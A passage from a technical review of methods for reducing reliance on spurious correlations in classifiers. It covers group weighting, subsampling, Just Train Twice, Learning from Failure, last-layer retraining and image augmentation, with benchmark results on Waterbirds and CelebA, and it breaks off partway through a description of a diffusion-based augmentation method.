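Subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit, so it can move the maximum-margin separator. In their later paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues compared subsampling with group weighting on CelebA, using ResNet-10 networks of increasing width. With weighting, the narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, and the networks wide enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. With subsampling, wider networks did better, and a wide one reached 84.9%. That network and the narrow weighted one both had an average accuracy of about 89%.

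To explain the difference, they analysed a linear model with three kinds of input. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each −1 or +1:

- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y
- a spurious feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a
- N noise features, which have mean 0 and carry no information about either

If N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's parameters then changes the output for that example but hardly changes it for any other. Memorising an example here means making this change, and each memorised example adds to the squared length of the parameter vector, ‖w‖².

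The maximum-margin separator points in the same direction as the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If the spurious feature is precise and the core feature is noisy, the lengths compare as follows, with positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃:

using the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min

using the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n

Here n_min is the number of examples that contradict the spurious feature, and n is the total number of examples. When n_min is a small enough share of n, the shortest solution relies on the spurious feature.

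Rough numbers for Waterbirds show how subsampling reverses this. Suppose that the bird itself is too unclear to classify in 10% of the images, whatever the group:

| | All images | After subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 224 |
| Images to memorise when using the background | 240 | 112 |
| Images to memorise when using the bird | about 480 | about 22 |

Weighting leaves the first column as it is, because a network has to memorise an exception only once, whatever its weight.

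The formal theorem applies only when at least 99.95% of the examples agree with the spurious feature, compared with 95% in Waterbirds. Then a model with enough noise features gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a related simulation with 90% agreement, where worst-group error was about 55% for the largest weighted models and 28.5% for the best small one. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran a version of the linear model with 1,200 noise features. Weighting and subsampling both solved the task at their best iteration, but worst-group accuracy under weighting then declined with further training.

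The explanation from Chaudhuri and colleagues, that larger groups contain more extreme examples, does not depend on memorisation. In their analysis, the background shifts each group's features by a fixed distance. If the extremes of the large groups reach further than those of the small groups by more than about twice that distance, the maximum-margin boundary lies where it would if the small groups did not exist. Weights can't move the boundary, but making the groups equally large can.

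Chaudhuri and colleagues also reduced the 2,048 final features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to four. A linear classifier on these four features reached a worst-group accuracy of 66% on Waterbirds with all the data and 89% after subsampling. On CelebA, the figures were 40% and 83%. A linear classifier can hardly memorise individual images with only four features, so its own memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain from subsampling. The experiment did not include group weights, and with so few features they might have worked as well.

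### When weights keep their effect

The simplest way to preserve the effect of weights is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small CNN on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without class weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With class weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

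In a simplified model of training, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the labels. This strength is about √R times as large for distinctions among common classes as for those among rare ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. With R = 10, distinctions among rare classes take about 3.2 times as long to learn. Weights proportional to 1/√(class frequency) remove this difference in learning time but do not change the final solution. This fits the finding that the best weighting runs on Waterbirds lasted only about three epochs. However, the model replaces image features with freely adjustable vectors, so it does not describe the competition between a bird and its background.

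Zhai and colleagues point to benchmarks based on real applications, where reweighting methods usually failed to beat ERM significantly even with early stopping.

Weights also keep their effect when a model cannot fit all its training data. This often happens in last-layer retraining, which keeps a network's features fixed and fits only the final linear classifier again. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best class weight for this case, assuming normally distributed features and squared loss. If π is the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight for the rare class should be

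ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7. The formula holds only if δ is less than 2π. For larger δ, no finite weight makes the classifier equally accurate on both classes.

In this setting, weighting gives lower error than subsampling. If the class means are each two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error of 5.5% on each class with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling, which discards 60% of the examples here. Subsampling therefore has an advantage only when the model can fit every training example. Tests on CelebA, with straight hair as the rare class, confirmed that smaller retraining sets need larger weights.

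Another option is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the fading on the exponential tail of the usual loss, and replace it for large margins with a polynomial one such as 1/m. A weight then divides the margin instead of shifting it:

w · (1/m) = 1 / (m/w)

Dividing by 21.4 matters as much when margins are around 1,000 as when they are around 2. Adding a constant to a class's output is another common correction for imbalance, but its effect fades for the same reason that the effect of ordinary weights does, whereas the effect of multiplying the output by a constant persists.

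Wang, Chatterji and colleagues analyzed two classes of unequal size and found that the best weight was proportional to the cube of the ratio of class sizes, far more than the usual formula gives. They then trained networks past the point of fitting every image, on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and on 2% of CelebA. In both cases, the weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss, by up to 9 points of test accuracy. With early stopping, the advantage remained statistically significant only for the cats and dogs. Subsampling with the usual loss was also competitive, so the new loss is most useful when training must continue until the network fits every image and no data can be discarded.

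## Finding and correcting the minority when groups are not labelled

Group weights, subsampling and group DRO require a record of which training images are exceptions to the shortcut, and most datasets don't have one. Several methods try to infer the exceptions from the network's behavior. They assume that a network learns the easy cue first, so its early mistakes are mainly on these exceptions.

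### Easy cues come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this assumption on images with two attributes, either of which could serve as the label. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears in its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of small photograph usually has its own type of image corruption. The attributes matched in 99% of the training images and were unrelated in the test images. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained on data without the correlation:

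| Label | Correlated attribute | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation did serious harm only when the correlated attribute was easier to learn than the label. In those cases, the loss on images that followed the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. When the label was easier to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

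Early losses can therefore reveal which images are exceptions to a shortcut, but only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to judge whether it is easier, although this takes much less work than labelling every image.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the early mistakes directly:

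1. Train a network f with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, E = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with those in E repeated λ times.

The final network minimises

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA. Sixty epochs is not short, but both Waterbirds networks were also trained with a low learning rate and the strong L2 penalty described earlier.

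The table gives worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets and two text datasets used earlier. It includes Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues built on their observation:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
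| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, but average accuracy fell from ERM's 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The gains also depend on how well the ERM baseline is tuned. In a comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, a carefully tuned ERM network matched Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and beat it on CelebA.

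Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to check which images the first network had misclassified. On Waterbirds, E contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Their figures imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Training images | Images in E | Count after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |
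| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |

More than half of E consists of waterbirds on water, which are not exceptions to the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. After the images in E are repeated, waterbirds make up about 56% of the birds on land and 67% of those on water, so the background is a weak clue to the class. If E did not include the waterbirds on water, waterbirds would make up only 13% of the birds on water, and water would become a sign of a landbird. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from E, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

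The choice of individual images mattered much less. Replacing every image in E with a random one from the same group gave 86.0%. Just Train Twice therefore seems to work by approximately balancing the groups.

Keeping E fixed also helps. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated E every 10 epochs with the second network's errors, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs. A related method, which at each step trains on the fraction of images with the highest loss, reached only 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among the images it selected varied between 1% and 10% during training.

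### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side and makes one of them rely on the shortcut deliberately. If p is the probability that this biased network gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1

The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the usual loss, −log p. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies correctly and little from the exceptions.

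The other network trains with the usual loss, weighted for each image by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the usual losses of the biased network and the second network on that image. If a waterbird on land has L_B = 4 and L_D = 1, its weight is 0.8. A landbird on land with L_B = 0.01 and L_D = 0.1 has a weight of 0.09.

With 99% matching images, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on Colored MNIST and from 22.7% to 41.4% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which used labels for the correlated attribute, reached 71.3% and 32.1%. On CelebA images that contradict the link between gender and hair colour, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

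Deliberately biasing the first network is essential. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the usual loss instead, accuracy was 49.9% on Colored MNIST and 25.2% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, hardly different from ordinary training. An ordinary network also partly learns the exceptions, so its losses no longer distinguish them from the other examples.

Nam and colleagues also collected training photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and test photographs of the same actions elsewhere. Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. This gain is harder to explain by the weighting of exceptions, because the training set was designed to contain few or none. Nam and colleagues attribute it to the emphasis on harder images, which may help even when there is no minority to find.

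### When errors point to the wrong images

A network can misclassify an image because the label is wrong. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were flipped, about 350 landbirds on land would have the label "waterbird", compared with about 50 real waterbirds on land. A first network that relies on the background would get both kinds wrong, and Just Train Twice would repeat both 100 times. The second network would then learn mainly that landbirds on land are waterbirds.

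*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites results that fit this account. The worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds was 84.6% with the original labels, 56.5% with 10% of the labels flipped and 2.7% with 30% flipped. The last figure is far worse than guessing, as expected if the second network had learned the wrong labels.

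A model can also misclassify examples because they are difficult. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set E, so nearly all the repeated examples came from other groups. Just Train Twice improved worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points there, compared with 14.1 on Waterbirds.

If the first network fits every training image, it makes no errors to collect, and the procedure reduces to ERM. Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that the method worked well between 40 and 60 epochs and less well outside that range.

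A network that has fitted every training image may still reveal the minority in other ways. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found that blurring the training images changed the predictions for about 70% of the minority images and at most 7.3% of the majority images. This result comes from a single run on Waterbirds, without a matched comparison with other methods, so it only suggests a direction for further work.

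### Refitting the last layer

The methods described so far retrain the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary, because an ERM network may already have learned the core features, as their test with plain grey backgrounds suggested. On ordinary images, the class scores of their Waterbirds networks were also close to the sum of the score for the bird alone and the score for the background alone. This suggests that it may be enough to correct only the final layer, which sets how much the bird and the background each count.

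Their method, deep feature reweighting, applies last-layer retraining to m images in which all groups are equally large. With φ(x) for the network's fixed features and labels coded as −1 and +1, the new weights w and offset b minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · φ(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σ_k |w_k|

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop features. This matters because the balanced set is small. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 images of waterbirds on land, so balancing the four groups leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images for 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues draw ten balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. They tune only the strength of the penalty.

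| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Refitted, worst group | ERM, average | Refitted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was 3 points better. Refitting needs no group labels for the training set, and once the features have been computed, it takes minutes even on ImageNet.

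Refitting works better on images that the network has not trained on. In results listed by Jo and colleagues, refitting on balanced training images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the network has memorised some of its training images, so their features separate the classes more cleanly than the features of new images do.

### Why refitting works

Later experiments seemed to show that refitting helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. If so, something other than balance must explain the improvement. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for that cause in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

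They began with a hypothesis about neural collapse. In neural collapse, long training shrinks the features of each class to a single point, the class mean. Majority images would dominate these means and bias the final layer. The features of held-out images would remain spread out, so refitting the final layer on them might bring it closer to a maximum-margin separator, which treats the groups more equally.

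Neither part of this hypothesis held up. The spread of features within classes did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The refitted layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin separator after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

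Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out images. On Waterbirds, for instance, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% of it followed by refitting on the other 20%.

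Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. A refitted network's worst-group accuracy was similar to that of an ERM network trained entirely at the held-out set's ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it was weaker on CelebA, where it dropped to 0.35 at one ratio.

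The earlier results have a similar explanation. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where each type of bird is evenly split between backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline had sampled the classes equally. Hill and colleagues found that this lowers worst-group accuracy on these datasets over the course of training, so refitting recovered accuracy that a better baseline would not have lost.

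A method called automatic feature reweighting also fits this explanation. It refits the last layer on unbalanced held-out images with weights proportional to

(1 / class size) · exp(−γ p)

where p is the ERM network's probability for the correct label. Images that the network finds difficult count more, which partly balances the groups. With γ = 0, only the balance between classes remains.

The experiments are good evidence that refitting's advantage comes from balanced data rather than from training in two stages. Hill and colleagues leave open why ERM learns core features that it hardly uses, and how better balance changes the weights on individual features. The result still favours refitting in practice, because balancing a few hundred held-out images is much easier than balancing a whole training set.

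### Weights from the geometry of the features

Instead of relying on errors, Jo and colleagues compare the training images with a small reference set. For Waterbirds it consists of the 599 validation images from the two minority groups. A network pretrained on ImageNet, with no training on Waterbirds, supplies the features φ. Within each class, the method then looks for the cheapest way to move the training images' total mass onto the reference images rⱼ:

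minimise Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(rⱼ)‖²

Here πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount of mass moved from training image i to reference image j. Every training image in a class starts with the same mass, and every reference image has to receive the same mass. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution also gives a number fᵢ for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more mass. The image's weight is then proportional to

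exp(−fᵢ / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Jo and colleagues then give both classes about the same total weight and cap extreme values. A single round of ordinary training with these weights follows.

| Group | Mean optimal-transport weight | Exact group weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.87 | 1.1 |
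| Waterbirds on land | 10.19 | 21.4 |

Compared with the exact weights calculated earlier from the group sizes, the inferred weights are close for landbirds but only about half as large for waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would still be right on about 64% of the data under the inferred weights, compared with 95% of the original data and 50% under the exact weights. Even so, worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. The inferred weights also vary within groups, and a waterbird on water gets more weight if the picture also includes some land.

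The main advantage appears when labels are wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after random flips of training labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

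A landbird with the label "waterbird" is compared only with reference images of waterbirds. Its features usually lie far from theirs, so it receives a low weight. END, an older method that uses the uncertainty of a network's predictions to choose images, is also stable under noise, but it starts from a lower accuracy and trains the full network twice. (The END figures come from its original paper.)

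In a control experiment, Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images and reached only 76.7%. With this distance, many training images close to the same few reference images can all receive high weights. Optimal transport prevents this by limiting the mass each reference image can receive.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a simpler geometric test. They compute each class's mean feature vector, then split each class into images closer to their own class's mean and images closer to another's. If the background dominates the features, a waterbird on land lies closer to the landbird mean, so the second set should contain the minority.

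Their analysis shows when this works. Suppose the core feature has the value y = ±1 and the spurious feature the value B · a, where a = ±1 agrees with y in a share ρ of the training images. The class means are then ±(1, (2ρ − 1)B), and the exceptions lie closer to the wrong mean if

(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

B has to exceed about 1.05 when ρ = 0.95 and about 1.41 when ρ = 0.75. A weak shortcut does not separate the groups, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge.

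Next, the method averages the centres of the two sets with equal weight, regardless of their sizes, to get a balanced centre for each class. It rescales the feature channels to bring each image closer to its class's balanced centre, then fits a new final layer on equal-sized samples from both sets. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it rose from 31.2% under ERM to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for Just Train Twice. In a separate test on Waterbirds, rescaling alone gave 87.9% and equal sampling alone 86.9%, so the gains from the two steps overlap considerably.

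### Where group labels are still needed

Most of these methods need no group labels in the training set but still use them in the validation set. Last-layer retraining uses the validation labels to build its balanced subset, optimal transport uses them to choose the reference images, and Just Train Twice uses them to choose T, λ and its other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5% for Just Train Twice and 44.1% for Learning from Failure.

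The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but 76.0% with about half as many. Optimal transport reached 89.8% with a tenth of its reference set (about 60 images), although it still used the validation groups to choose its settings.

Jo and colleagues also tested a version without group labels. They used the whole validation set as the reference and chose the settings by average accuracy, which gave 89.3% on Waterbirds. But this validation set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Because the backgrounds were already balanced within each class, the images contained the information that group labels would have supplied, which would not be true of a validation set drawn at random from the training data.

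The clustering method raises the same concern, because Li and colleagues fit their rescaling on the validation images. Balance alone does not seem to explain their result, since replacing the inferred sets with random ones reduced worst-group accuracy to 74.0%. But the method might do worse with an unbalanced validation set. Their comparison also lists Just Train Twice as needing no group labels in validation, although the 86.7% they quote for it came from tuning on those labels.

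### Texture bias on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues are the only ones among these researchers who tested a remedy for texture bias on ImageNet. They kept the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 and refitted its last layer on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), alone or together with ordinary photographs. The table compares this with training the whole network:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Renditions | Corrupted photographs |
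|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer on SIN | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer on SIN and ImageNet | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network on SIN | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network on SIN and ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Shape-ResNet | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

The table also shows that joint training on SIN and photographs raises shape bias only to 34.7%, and that Shape-ResNet, the version fine-tuned on photographs, has a slightly lower shape bias than the ordinary network.

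Refitting the last layer on SIN and photographs gave about two thirds of the increase in shape bias that joint training of the whole network gave, and most of the gain on renditions. But it gave only 0.9 of the 5.9 points gained on corrupted photographs. An ordinary network therefore seems to have many of the features it needs to recognise drawings and paintings, while robustness to corruption depends more on changing the features. The gap between 34.0% and 81.4% for the two networks fitted on SIN alone also shows that the last layer is only part of the reason for texture bias.

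In this experiment, the images in which texture no longer predicts the label came from style transfer, not from a minority found within ImageNet. Refitting only made use of them. The cue in Corrupted CIFAR-10, which Nam and colleagues describe as texture, is an artificial corruption of the whole image, and at least 0.5% of the training images break its link to the label. Such exceptions hardly exist in ImageNet, so a method that searches for them has little to find. The images a first network misclassifies there would probably also include similar breeds, small objects and wrong labels, so repeating those images in training would not single out texture.

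## Balancing the data with edited or generated images

When a training set contains few or no exceptions to a shortcut, researchers can create them by pasting, editing or generating images until the spurious attribute no longer predicts the class. Group weights produce the same balance, but only by counting the few existing exceptions more heavily.

On Waterbirds, group weights make each waterbird on land count 21.4 times, yet the network still trains on only 56 such birds. Because the dataset's creators pasted every bird onto its background, anyone with the cut-out birds could also paste each one onto the other type of background:

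| Group | Original images | With each bird on both backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,682 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1,113 |
| Total | 4,795 | 9,590 |

Waterbirds would then make up 23% of the birds on either background. A network relying on the background would have to memorise 4,795 exceptions instead of 240, so the shortcut would lose the advantage Sagawa and colleagues attribute to it.

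Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested whether different exceptions help more than repeated ones. They used Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where colour or corruption usually matches the class. Exceptions made up 1% or 5% of the dataset, and the researchers sampled them so that they filled 1% or 50% of each training batch. The last two columns give accuracy on test images without the correlation:

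| Exceptions in the dataset | Exceptions in each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Using five times as many different exceptions helped more than repeating the original few until they filled half of each batch, but the best results required both. The additional exceptions came from the same source as the rest of the data. Edited or generated images may be less faithful, so they could probably help no more than these exceptions did.

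### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and replaced the backgrounds. They used an algorithm to cut out each object, then pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class and kept the object's label. They made each background from another photograph by covering its object with tiles copied from the surroundings. This method requires no group labels, but it does require the location of each object, which ImageNet provides as bounding boxes for some of its images.

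To measure how much a classifier depends on the background, they compared two kinds of pasted image:

background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with backgrounds from random classes

Both kinds of image contain cut-and-paste artefacts, so the artefacts alone should not create a gap in accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes scored 89.9% on one kind and 75.6% on the other, a gap of 14.3 points.

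Training on images with random backgrounds, rather than on the original photographs, raised accuracy on random-background images by 17.3 points. When shown backgrounds without objects, the resulting network chose the right class only 15% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It was also less accurate on unedited photographs. Some loss is to be expected, because the networks trained on original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly.

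### Swapping the biased appearance

Pasting requires someone to decide that the background is the problem. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, instead let a biased classifier determine what to change:

1. Train a classifier to rely on the shortcut, with the same loss as in Learning from Failure.
2. Give each training image the score |c − p|, where c is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is its highest class probability. A correct answer with p = 0.98 scores 0.02, and a wrong one with p = 0.9 scores 0.9. Treat images with above-average scores as exceptions.
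3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to separate an image's content from its style. During this training, compare styles mainly in the regions that the biased classifier relies on.
4. Combine the content of an ordinary image with the style of an exception, and keep the label of the image that supplied the content.

When 1% of the training images were exceptions, BiaSwap raised accuracy from 48.8% to 83.7% on Colored MNIST and from 24.5% to 32.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Learning from Failure reached 70.1% and 29.3%. The researchers also built a dataset of faces to be classified as young or old, in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. BiaSwap raised accuracy on the exceptions in this dataset from 51.0% to 58.9%. On the photographs of actions in typical places, it scored 52.4%, hardly better than Learning from Failure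 at 52.1%.

The method needs no group labels, but it is unreliable at identifying exceptions among complex images. On the face images, its precision averaged 66% across the two categories.

Kim, Lee and Choo also tried AdaIN stylisation with random paintings. It lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 40.8% on Colored MNIST and from 74.9% to 69.9% on a balanced set of faces. Stylisation could destroy the shape of a digit, and it changed the texture of a face but not the person's apparent gender. Both results show that an edit has to target the shortcut, but neither counts against stylisation as a remedy for texture bias.

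Lee and colleagues swap features instead of pixels. One encoder learns the object's features, z_object, and another learns those of the shortcut, z_bias, again with the help of a deliberately biased classifier. For images A and B, the method then forms

z_swap = [z_object(A), z_bias(B)]

and trains the main classifier to predict the label of A. This makes new exceptions out of ordinary images, without group labels and without the need to draw a convincing picture.

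When 1% of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, the method reached 81.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST and 36.5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 61.9% and 33.1% for Learning from Failure. Swapping began after 10,000 training steps. When it began immediately, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 72.3%, slightly below the 74.0% reached without any swapping. Early in training, the two sets of features still overlap, so a swap also changes part of the object while the label stays the same.

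### Mixing images of the same class

LISA, a method from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, blends pairs of training images:

x_mix = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In one mode, the two images have the same label but different backgrounds. Every blend then contains some land and some water, whichever type of bird it shows. In the other mode, the images share a background but have different labels, and LISA mixes the labels in the same proportions. The label then changes while the type of background stays the same.

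Choosing the pairs requires group labels on Waterbirds. It also requires exceptions, because with two perfectly matched backgrounds neither mode would find any pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Group weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Blends of arbitrary pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
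| Arbitrary pairs with group weights | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA beat group weights by 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 6.0 on CelebA and 3.4 on CivilComments. The Waterbirds lead is small enough to be due to chance. On CelebA, blending arbitrary pairs and using group weights came within 1.3 points of LISA, so LISA's choice of pairs adds little there.

### Composing shape, texture and background

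Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, generate an image from three separate parts:

image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Here m is a mask that is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f is the object's texture and b is the background. A separate network generates each part from a class label and random noise. During training, all three networks receive the same label, and the combined image has to match one from an existing image generator. Further losses push the mask towards the object's outline, fill the texture with patches from inside the object, and remove the object from the background.

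Once trained, the three networks can each take a different class label. One resulting image has the shape of a rabbit and the texture of a cabbage, with a valley as the background. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow a billion combinations of shape, texture and background. The method doesn't need group labels, but it requires images that divide neatly into one object and a background, and many medical images don't.

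Sauer and Geiger tested the method on three sets of handwritten digits in which colour or texture predicted the digit in training but was random in testing. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
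| With recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The middle row is a control. Ordinary generated images reproduce the correlation in the training data, and adding them hardly helped, so the gain comes from the new combinations.

On ImageNet, which is harder, the classifier had shared features and three outputs, one each for predicting the class of the shape, the texture and the background. The shape output had a shape bias of 54.8%, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Averaging the three outputs gave an accuracy of 74.0%, down from the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1%.

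Sauer and Geiger also measured the background gap on the nine broad classes:

| Training | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and recombined images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Pasted images with random backgrounds | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

Training on recombined images reduced the gap by 4.0 points, but 2.8 of these came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. The network trained on pasted images had almost no gap but was the least accurate on both kinds of background, probably because its training set was much smaller. A classifier can therefore have a small gap and still perform poorly. Stylisation left the gap unchanged, presumably because a repainted forest is still recognisable as a forest.

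### Edits guided by text

More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate or edit images to fit a written description. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, call their method ALIA. It needs no group labels and works in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes every training image.
2. A language model condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "near a large body of water", without mentioning the class.
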